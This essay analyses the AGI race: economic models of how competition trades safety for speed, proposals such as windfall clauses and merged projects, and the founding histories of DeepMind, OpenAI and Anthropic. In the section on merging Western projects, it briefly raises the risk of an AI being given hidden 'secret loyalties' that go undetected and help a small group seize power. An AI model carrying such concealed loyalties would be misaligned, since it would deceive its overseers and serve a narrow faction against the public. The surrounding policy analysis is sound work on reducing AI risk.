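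Suppose unsafe developers are 50 percent faster. If everyone is unsafe, they win the prize 1.5 times as quickly but keep it only if they avoid a setback. When the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33 percent, they would all do better if everyone were safe.

A safe developer wins half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, and does so 1.5 times as quickly in both cases. If developers meet both kinds equally often, being unsafe brings in 4.5 times as much before setbacks. Safety spreads only if setbacks destroy an unsafe developer's winnings more than about 78 percent of the time. When the chance of such a setback is between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but competition makes them unsafe.

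With five teams, the upper figure rises to 94 percent because a safe team gets a share of the prize only if the other four are safe too, which is less likely than one rival being safe. The lower figure stays at 33 percent, so the range in which competition drives out safety widens.

Han and colleagues find that below 33 percent, unsafe development is better for everyone, and they warn that regulating it could do harm. But they count only the developers' gains and losses. Even in their version with shared setbacks, the harm falls on the teams in the race. A company that risks its own money at odds of one in four may be making a reasonable bet, but the same bet is much harder to defend when it puts everyone's lives at risk.

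Short timelines give a careful developer a reason to worry about this model beyond the number of rivals. A company that expects AGI in two years may be willing to sacrifice its customers to win the race, but it would have to keep them happy if it expected AGI to take 20 years.

### When money is limited

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Polborn also co-wrote the earlier paper, which used different assumptions and found that extra competitors made everyone more careful. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that extra laboratories make each one race harder, because each considers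 only its own share of the danger.

Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted in UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a firm would suffer from the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is close to the argument for building AGI first, but it involves no concern for safety, so a careless developer could use it just as easily.

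Giving every firm more money always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the size of the market. In a small market, extra money can make AGI safer because firms spend some of it on safety. Past the critical size, it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Wider belief in short timelines tends to attract new firms as well as money, so it could push the industry past the critical size.

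The model also predicts that if a careful firm can convincingly commit itself to going slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals will slow down too. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the same reasoning explains why some AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on AI, because a rule that binds everyone lets each company be more careful without falling behind.

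### Sharing the prize

Companies could also make losing less painful by adopting a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the Armstrong model with public information. Because the winner keeps less, losing matters less, so the clause has the same effect as reducing the teams' enmity.

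In a race with an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 without a clause, and its expected payoff is also 0.3. Suppose all the teams value each dollar they give away at 60 cents, because they like the causes that receive it. If every team promises to give away about 80 percent of the prize, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. The prize is then worth only about 0.68 to the leader, but it is certain to avoid a disaster, so its expected payoff more than doubles.

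Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to sign as the race becomes more dangerous. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 2, firms gain by pledging everything if they value a donated dollar at about 58 cents or more. With five firms, the threshold falls to about 33 cents by their formula. Firms would accept this much worse deal to avoid the more dangerous five-firm race.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which becomes harder as the number of competitors grows. The winner also has to keep its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with AGI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it. Money also may not be the main source of enmity. Amodei objects to authoritarian states building AI first because of the power it would give them, and a promise to donate their profits would be unlikely to change his mind.

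### Merging the competitors

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage mergers. In their model, merging two of five teams lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent if nobody knows anyone's capability, but only from 67 to 61 percent if everybody does (again with *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1). The risk would fall further if the merged team were more capable than either original team, since it would then have a larger lead.

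Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses combining all Western AGI development into one project. That would remove most of the racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. A single project would also have fewer systems to secure and could get more government help.

But competitors also have the expertise to find faults in each other's systems, and they gain from exposing them. Some publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Forethought thinks it would probably be easier for a single project to give its AI secret loyalties without being caught, because fewer independent experts would be able to expose them. The project would also work very closely with the US government, and it would have less need to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse AI. All this would make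 it easier for a small group to seize power.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the results. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause. If both countries merged their projects, two competitors would remain in the race, the number Polborn found most dangerous.

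Forethought's best guess is that merging projects would do more harm than good because it concentrates power, though it calls this very uncertain. It also puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates. Someone who put that chance at 50 percent might accept much more concentration of power to reduce racing, but they would still need to know who would run the merged project. If Yudkowsky is right that a merged project is only as good as its worse half, a careful company that joined three careless ones could lose the qualities that made its success desirable.

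Other arrangements fall between one project and many. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve any training run meant to produce a much more capable model, while companies stayed separate and continued to check one another. Or a single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with several companies that would adapt and sell them.

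## How belief that AGI is near brings in competitors

When few people expect AGI soon, those who do can work on it with little competition. They can hire researchers nobody else is bidding for, buy chips at ordinary prices and choose methods that most of the field thinks are hopeless. They lose this advantage as the belief that AGI may be near spreads, and they can lose it quickly because the newcomers are often much richer than they are.

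Suppose a project has spent $100 million a year for five years, $500 million in total, when a large company decides that AGI is near and starts spending $1 billion a year. If the project keeps spending at the same rate, the company gains $900 million a year on it and passes its total spending after 500/900 of a year, or about seven months. If the same money buys twice as much computing every two years, the company will have bought more computing than the project after about three months, because the project bought much of its computing when it was more expensive.

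The company's progress won't necessarily match its spending, though, because ten times the money rarely produces ten times as many ideas. The project's staff have learned to work together and know from five years of failed experiments what not to try, while the company still has to find people and wait for its data centres. But the company can read the project's papers and hire away some of its researchers, so it doesn't have to repeat all five years.

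A richer developer can also back the wrong method. *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, recounts how, around 2019, DeepMind underestimated scaling laws, the regular improvements in models as developers give them more data and computing power. DeepMind fell behind OpenAI for a while despite having Google's money.

How much an early believer loses also depends on how long before AGI other companies start to believe in it. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by August 2026 it counted as one of the four American giants, so a newcomer with enough money needs at most three years to join the leaders. Most rich companies will be too late if AGI arrives a year after they start to believe in it, but if it takes ten years, the early believer's head start will hardly matter.

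### From DeepMind to Stargate

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalls that British venture capitalists were confused by his plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He wanted AGI mainly as a tool for science. DeepMind had a couple of million dollars, its founders took no salary, and for months its system couldn't win a single point at the video game Pong.

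Peter Thiel, an American investor, was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few people agreed with it. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer of Mallaby's book finds "too mainstream" a bizarre judgment for 2012. In 2014 DeepMind sold itself to Google, mainly because Google credibly promised enough computing power. Google DeepMind is now at the front of the field.

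Hassabis had hoped there would be no race. He told his Stanford audience that he would have liked to build AGI in a research centre like CERN, where the best scientists could criticise one another's ideas and make sure they understood each step. This might have delayed AGI by ten years, but the centre could have produced specialised tools such as AlphaFold in the meantime. He had worried for years about what would happen when other ambitious technology leaders realised how important AI would be.

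OpenAI was the first major competitor founded in response to DeepMind. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build AGI first. In June 2015 he told Musk that the new laboratory should aim to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed starting with seven to ten people. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk, at the trial of his lawsuit against Altman, traced OpenAI's founding to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist".

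Musk's belief in short timelines also helped to create OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind. In a February 2016 message in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, he thought DeepMind's chance of creating AGI would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and he told OpenAI to do whatever it took to hire the best people. DeepMind didn't build AGI in that time. Altman was less sure that the project made sense. Barchart quotes him recalling that AGI "sounded crazy" and that DeepMind "seemed impossibly far ahead". OpenAI is now one of the leading companies, and in September 2026 it was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

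Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's founding was a disaster. As he understood it, Hassabis had been trying to give DeepMind a lead of about two years over everyone else, which Yudkowsky called adequate, "before Elon blew it up". He accused Musk of starting an arms race and making openness fashionable. Mallaby's history describes a similar sense of betrayal. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board, held at SpaceX, and then helped to start a rival.

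It is hard to know how much OpenAI hurt DeepMind's chances. In July 2017 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that Google Brain, a separate laboratory inside Google, had about 100,000 graphics chips and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. So DeepMind had competitors much better equipped than OpenAI, although Google could have merged Brain into DeepMind, as it did in 2023. DeepMind's later mistake about scaling might have cost it a two-year lead anyway. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was inadequate in other ways, so even with the lead it would have needed to change a lot.

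Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and weren't confident that it would go well. Anthropic is now one of the largest companies in the field. It reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier.

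Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in 2023. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) described both men as trying to build superintelligence to save humanity from it. Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They raised $1 billion within three months, but the company is still behind the leaders.

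The big programmes of 2025 had more ordinary aims. In January OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to build data centres in the United States, and promised it would secure American leadership in AI and create hundreds of thousands of jobs. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab to make AI easier to understand and customise. Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work around "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Meta is now close to the leaders.

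Many of the early founders feared AGI, because at the time almost everyone who took it seriously enough to build it also took its dangers seriously. Once the belief that AGI was near spread, people could enter simply because AGI looked profitable or good for their country. A safety-focused developer therefore faces more rivals, who are probably less worried on average. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in 2017, when he said that if somebody persuaded another rich organisation or government to start an AGI project, that project would almost certainly lack the understanding needed to make AGI safe.

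Companies already in the race have tried to keep others out. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, Altman said he wanted to release a small language model, about as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer Simon Willison quotes the email, which became public in Musk's lawsuit. Two months after the email, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed investors what kind of product a new AI company could sell.

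### Who started the race

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai at least partly blames MIRI for the race. He argues that its plan to build a world-altering AI "predictably inspired" DeepMind and OpenAI to join in, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money. His evidence is that Shane Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky, who later introduced him to Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring a DeepMind founder and connecting the company with Thiel. Conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress then contributed to the founding of OpenAI.

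Steven Byrnes replies that Wei Dai has confused MIRI's plan with its publicity. Yudkowsky could have given talks and introduced people without trying to build anything, and MIRI could have tried to build an AI without publicity. Byrnes doubts that Hassabis started DeepMind to beat MIRI. He guesses that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail and saw it as a safety group whose work was irrelevant to building powerful AI. DeepMind's research took a very different direction from MIRI's.

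Byrnes thinks that loud warnings about AGI probably brought it closer, because people who heard that it might destroy the world also heard that it might be possible to build. But the warnings also created the field of alignment research, and he leans towards telling people when their lives are at risk. Wei Dai himself advised in 2004 that more resources go into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI. If publicity caused the race, that advice might have caused it too.

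The evidence fits Byrnes's distinction, but not the idea that warnings were the main reason DeepMind and OpenAI were founded. When Legg heard the talk in 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to speed up AGI and hadn't yet begun to warn about it. Hassabis had wanted to build AGI since he was a teenager and says he would have pursued it at a university if he had to. The introduction to Thiel mattered more clearly, since DeepMind had so little other money. Fear of AGI was part of OpenAI's reason for building it. Altman and Musk had reached a conclusion similar to MIRI's about who should build AGI first, though they weren't copying its plan.

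Others think commercial success would have started the race anyway. Hassabis said at Stanford that the biggest scientific surprise of the last 15 years was how well transformers, the design behind today's language models, learned language from the internet. Language models became a product that companies could improve with engineering and money, and that "changed the dynamic". Mallaby concludes that the incentives to go gradually "crumbled" once consumers embraced ChatGPT.

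OpenAI made ChatGPT, and its founders started OpenAI because they were afraid of Google. Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have released a popular chatbot, though perhaps later. Google had announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but hadn't opened it to the general public. Anthropic had built one too, but its founders came from OpenAI. The early believers therefore seem to have influenced when the race started and who took part more than whether it would happen.

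Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer isn't convinced, because Altman and Musk seem to have started OpenAI for reasons unrelated to China, and countries have cooperated on nuclear weapons despite being more hostile to each other than the United States and China are today.

### Money, staff and governments

In January 2025 *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a post urging people in AI safety to rethink their plans, described how widely the belief that AGI is near had spread. Altman and Amodei had both said they expected AGI within three years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast for AGI had been about 2040 until early 2023 and had since fallen to about 2030. Nearly everyone the writer knew with longer timelines had shortened them.

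People had disagreed years earlier about whether excitement of this kind would produce more competitors. Raemon (2018), in *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, had urged readers to plan for AGI within 10 to 20 years. One commenter argued that progress had permanently enlarged the field by attracting money and programmers and encouraging more ambition. Another doubted that this would bring AGI closer, because companies might hire people to build AI for customers without adding many AGI researchers, just as they had hired huge numbers of web developers without creating more experts in the theory of computation. Excitement about AI had also collapsed before, in periods known as AI winters.

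Events have mostly supported the first commenter, because companies are trying to develop AGI from the same language models they sell to customers. Every customer for a coding assistant now helps to pay for that work. Entering the field has also become easier. As *The Game Board has been Flipped* points out, DeepSeek published its method for training reasoning models, so anyone with a good base model could build one at little extra cost.

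Investment has grown even faster than the number of competitors. Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, first planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). In 2025, OpenAI and its partners planned to invest $500 billion in Stargate over four years, though they hadn't yet secured the money.

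Anthropic has raised $141 billion, roughly a thousand times as much as OpenAI raised from its donors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the $141 billion figure from the company's filing to sell shares and reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure alone at $417 billion. In 2017 Sutskever thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. The figures aren't directly comparable because much of Anthropic's computing will serve customers, but a project with only $10 billion to spend would now struggle to keep up.

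Wider awareness is only one reason for these costs. Sutskever explained in 2017 that a large cluster of chips had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not much bigger ones, so universities could compete with Google. New techniques then let researchers use hundreds of chips on a single experiment. He estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. This change would have made competing more expensive for early believers even if nobody else had believed in AGI.

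Researchers' pay rose early. OpenAI offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year in 2015. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make them "massive counteroffers", and the day after OpenAI launched, it raised everyone's salary by $100,000. By February 2016 it was offering new recruits $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000. One candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, and Facebook had verbally offered another researcher about $1.25 million.

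The candidate at Facebook was still "very close to saying yes", so a mission could make up for a large pay cut. That is a limited advantage for a safety-focused developer. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher who would give up half a million dollars a year for a good cause may not give up $100 million, and could do a lot for AI safety with the money.

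**Governments** took longer to get involved, but OpenAI's founders expected that they eventually would. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied by proposing that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a company that also made hardware, and at some later date become a government project. By January 2025 the American government was helping AI companies get permits for data centres, and Altman had a prominent place at President Trump's inauguration.

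A government can protect a careful developer from theft or help it build faster, but it can also punish the developer for its views. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Developers did not face this risk before governments cared about AGI.

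Belief that AGI is near also makes companies hurry, because each expects the others to act soon. Mallaby found that OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Google eventually put OpenAI under the same pressure, and OpenAI declared a "code red", according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*.

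### Safety staff, laws and public pressure

Awareness of AGI also brings people and money to safety work. An organiser who was trying to train new researchers in 2018 estimated that the whole field of AI safety had about 50 people. He wrote that many talented people wanted to join, but the path was long and lonely, and nobody could promise them a paid job at the end. The leading AI companies now employ safety teams, and young researchers who worry about AGI no longer have to explain to employers what AGI is.

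Safety work can fall behind even as its staff grows. If AI companies grew from 500 researchers to 10,000 in a few years, and their safety staff grew from 50 to 500, safety would have ten times as many people, but its share of researchers would fall from 10 to 5 percent. The larger staff matters more if one safety method works for every system, and the smaller share matters more if each new model needs its own safety work.

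Belief in short timelines also changes what safety researchers do. *The Game Board has been Flipped* advised people to give much less weight to projects that would take several years, and suggested working inside leading companies or explaining the danger to the public. This makes sense if AGI is two years away, but if it takes ten, researchers will regret abandoning their slower projects.

Laws could help a careful developer more than extra staff would, because they would make its rivals take some of the same precautions. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei described early government action as good but at least a year behind the technology. At the same time, Anthropic published a proposal for laws on testing the most advanced models. Hassabis also wants governments to act, but he warns that any rule written two years ago would now be about "ancient history". He favours regulation that officials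 can change quickly.

Voters could push governments in that direction. Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, told Hassabis that surveys showed Americans had a very negative view of AI, and Hassabis agreed they were right to be concerned. But public interest in AI doesn't always become pressure for safety. After ChatGPT's release, the danger that AI might destroy humanity seemed likely to remain part of public debate. By January 2025 the big stories were DeepSeek and Stargate, and most coverage ignored that danger.

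Belief that AGI is near brings rivals funding sooner than it brings regulation. Sutskever raised $1 billion in three months, while a law can take years to pass and longer to enforce. For some time after investors start to believe in AGI, a careful developer therefore faces better-funded rivals with little help from the law. If AGI comes during that period, wider awareness will have hurt the developer's chances, though governments may have time to pass and enforce laws if AGI takes longer.

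### Whether early excitement costs less than it seems

Some people who worry about AGI think early excitement does less harm than it seems, because time is more valuable close to AGI than long before it. Like Bostrom, they expect safety research to go faster once researchers can study the real systems. They also expect governments to be more attentive by then. Early excitement also uses up some of the easy progress. If investors invest heavily now, companies do sooner what they would have done later anyway, but they still have to wait for better chips and for new engineers to learn the field.

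For example, suppose AGI is ten years away, with five years of weak AI followed by five years of powerful AI. An impressive product then brings powerful AI forward by a year but AGI by only six months. That leaves four years of weak AI and five and a half of powerful AI. In the table, one unit is a year of safety work with weak AI.

| Value of a year of safety work with powerful AI | Total without the excitement | Total with it |
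| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 10 | 9.5 |
| 2 units | 15 | 15 |
| 10 units | 55 | 59 |

If safety work is twice as useful in the later period, the world neither gains nor loses, and if it is ten times as useful, the world gains. The result depends heavily on the six-month figure. If the product brought AGI forward by a full year, the world would lose a year of weak AI and gain nothing.

Critics doubt that early progress slows later progress at all. In preliminary work with limited data, researchers found no sign that large advances in AI and other technologies were followed by slower growth. Excitement can also change the direction of research. The success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 persuaded companies to build ever larger general-purpose models. Some critics think smaller, specialised systems would have been safer, so in their view the excitement made the technology more dangerous as well as bringing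 it sooner.

Even people who find the argument plausible tend to think it stopped applying around 2020, when GPT-3 was released. By then, more excitement mainly took away time that safety researchers needed.

The argument is also about the world as a whole, and a particular developer may do worse even when the world does better. In the table's last row, the world gets more useful safety work, but a careful project that was alone during the years of weak AI has less time to build a lead before richer companies arrive. It also has the most competitors during the extra six months with powerful AI.

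### What a careful developer can still try

A developer can no longer build towards AGI almost unnoticed, as DeepMind could in 2010, because its data centres are too large and its rivals are watching. It may still surprise them with its method, because companies that agree AGI is near can all be wrong about how to build it. OpenAI surprised DeepMind by betting on scale when it had far fewer chips than Google. But the advantage from such a surprise probably wouldn't last long today, since several companies copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

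Developers can also no longer hire most talented people cheaply. A safety-focused developer can still pay some people less than they would earn elsewhere, but only while they believe it is more careful than its competitors, and it can't staff a whole company this way. The uncontested two-year lead that Hassabis reportedly wanted now looks unattainable unless governments remove some of the competitors or one company's AI starts to improve itself much faster than the others'.

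However, wider awareness has made it much easier for a careful developer to raise money and stay independent. DeepMind ran short of funds when few investors believed in AGI, and had to give up much of its control to Google to get enough computing power. Anthropic started 11 years after DeepMind, when two well-known laboratories already existed, and still caught up with both. Mowshowitz expects its founders to keep running it more or less indefinitely through a special share, even though it has taken $141 billion from investors.

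But investors expect something in return for their money. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The founders may have the votes to refuse investors who want more speed, but they have told them that the business depends on self-improving AI.

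## What developers know about their rivals and about the danger

A company can believe that AGI is near without knowing how close its rivals are or how likely AGI is to cause a disaster. Anyone can look up the test scores of a competitor's latest model, but researchers still disagree widely about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as a permanent loss of human control.

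### Learning how close a rival is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that knew one another's capabilities usually took more risks. That model assumed that the team with the best performance always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They keep most of the earlier model, with two competitors whose performance *k* is their capability minus their safety, but they make the chance that competitor 1 wins

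*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is zero, all developers are equally likely to win, regardless of performance. If two developers perform equally well and one then cuts its safety by 0.1, a tenth of the maximum possible cut, its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 55 percent when *m* is 2, 65 percent when *m* is 6 and 95 percent when *m* is 30. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because they make cutting corners more tempting.

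Revealing developers' capabilities to one another can make them more or less careful, depending on how close they are. When the gap is large, they feel less pressure to skip precautions, because the leader can take them and stay ahead, and the laggard has little hope of catching up without them. Developers who learn that they are close cut safety drastically, because a small gain in performance could decide the race.

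In one worked case, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When luck matters a lot, even a developer level with its rival gains little by cutting corners, so both become much more careful once they know each other's capabilities. If capabilities are secret, their caution grows more slowly as luck matters more, because neither learns when the other has no real chance of winning. At the other extreme, where the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk in this case at about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or secret.

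Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the model with history. President Eisenhower gave America's satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The Americans then saw that they were slightly behind and rushed their own satellite into orbit by January. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Openness can also discourage a race when one competitor is far ahead. Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they can see how far ahead the nuclear powers are, and neither is willing to risk a race. These cases fit the model, but a few chosen examples can't test it, and Argentina and Brazil have other reasons for restraint, including the threat of international retaliation.

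The leading American AI companies are in a position like that of the United States and the Soviet Union at the time of Sputnik. They can see one another's benchmark scores and know that only a few months separate them. America's lead over China is larger, but still much smaller than a nuclear power's lead over Brazil.

Developers who believe in short timelines may also see the race as more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans knew enough to forecast when they would have a bomb. They invested heavily, and they later went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect fast progress, or feel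 sure how to achieve it, probably think that small advantages will settle the race. A company that thinks AGI will be a larger version of today's models can expect to gain much more by skipping a month of tests than one that thinks AGI needs a discovery nobody has made. Wider belief that AGI is near could therefore make developers less careful even if it brought in no new competitors.

### Racing a rival that isn't racing

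Developers can also be wrong about their rivals. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two occasions when some of the cleverest people of their generation hurried to beat an opponent that wasn't trying to win.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd urged President Roosevelt to support work on an atomic bomb, because they feared Germany would build one first. In June 1942 Germany decided not to build one. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the German project's principal scientist, also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Americans didn't know Germany had given up. Their project cost 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, and Belfield thinks it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by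 a decade. The Soviet Union also stole enough information from it to test its own bomb in 1949.

The second mistake was the "missile gap". In 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within two or three years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the Americans would conclude that they were too far behind to compete. Instead, the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about 40. Belfield thinks the mistake brought the build-up of these missiles forward by around five years.

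Learning the truth about the rival didn't stop either the bomb project or the missile build-up. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the bomb project, found out in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme, and he resigned. No other scientist did, and officials threatened to deport him if he told colleagues why he was leaving. Officials classified the 1961 missile estimate above top secret, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles. Good information about a rival is therefore most useful before a project has acquired money, staff and supporters. Secrecy that protects a project's lead can also keep people from learning that the lead is unnecessary.

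Readers of the essay objected that this was hindsight, since a German bomb was a real and terrible possibility in 1939. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. His essay also mentions a case of underestimating a rival, in which American experts expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build its bomb and it needed four years. Another reader objected that such cases hadn't affected his conclusions. Belfield replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale and hadn't tried to find out which mistake was more common. His cases show how much harm overestimating a rival can do, but they don't justify assuming that a rival is weak.

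AI companies in 2026 know that others are racing. In 2022 Belfield put the cost of a national sprint to AGI at about $84 billion a year, and OpenAI and its partners have since planned to spend $125 billion a year on Stargate alone. Companies can more easily be wrong about China's aims, or about what a competitor has built and not released. OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour about Anthropic. Satellite images can reveal how many missiles a country has, but not what an AI model can do. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), warns that AI advances are easy to fake and that software is harder to verify than traditional weapons.

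### When danger makes developers slow down

A developer has a reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is close to AGI, and a reason to slow down if it learns that AGI is dangerous, though perhaps only if the rival slows down too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow down.

In their model, both firms risk a disaster once either firm's capability passes a threshold, and the risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Safety research raises the threshold at a fixed rate, which is slower than the firms can advance at full speed. "Pacing" means keeping level with the threshold. A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises.

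Suppose a firm gains one unit of capability a year at full speed, but safety research can cover only half a unit. A firm that keeps to the pace of safety research then gains half a unit a year less than one that races. Each unit raises a firm's own profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. If both firms race, their profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than if both keep to the slower pace. If only one firm slows down, it gives up about 10 points of growth, because its rival's progress lowers its profits whether or not it races.

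If the risk is the same everywhere above the threshold, those two figures divide the outcomes.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What the firms do |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5 percent | Race |
| 5 to 10 percent | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10 percent | Pace |

In general, the lower limit is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper limit is (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, *α* is what a firm gains from its own progress and *β* is what it loses from its rival's progress.

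When the risk is low, both firms consider the extra profit worth the danger, so they would race even if they trusted each other. At intermediate risk, both would prefer to slow down together, but neither will slow down for a rival that is going to race regardless. Even a tiny loss can be enough to keep a firm racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a slight lead races because it would earn about 1.5 percent less by slowing down for such a rival than by racing at once. When the risk is high, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will, because this removes the danger until the rival catches up, so a race in which both firms always go at full speed can't last.

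The firms can also wait too long to pace themselves. If they are already far above the threshold, they would have to give up a lot of growth while safety research caught up, and the danger would continue in the meantime. They then keep racing even at levels of risk that would otherwise have led them to pace themselves.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If that research covered 0.8 units a year in the example, the limits would fall to 2 and 4 percent, because the firms would give up less growth by staying safe.

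"Low" risk here means low enough for a firm to accept for higher profits. In the example, both firms would still race at a risk of 4 percent a year, which adds up to about one in three over a decade. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. A safety-focused developer counts that harm, so it would want to pace at levels of risk where its rival would rather race.

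Pacing is also harder when firms can hide their progress. Suppose each firm sees what its rival has built only when the rival releases it, a year later. A firm that has promised to pace could secretly race for that year and build a lead of half a unit. The rival would then start racing too, but it couldn't catch up. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can gain by cheating, and if the lag is long enough, the firm does better by cheating than by keeping its promise.

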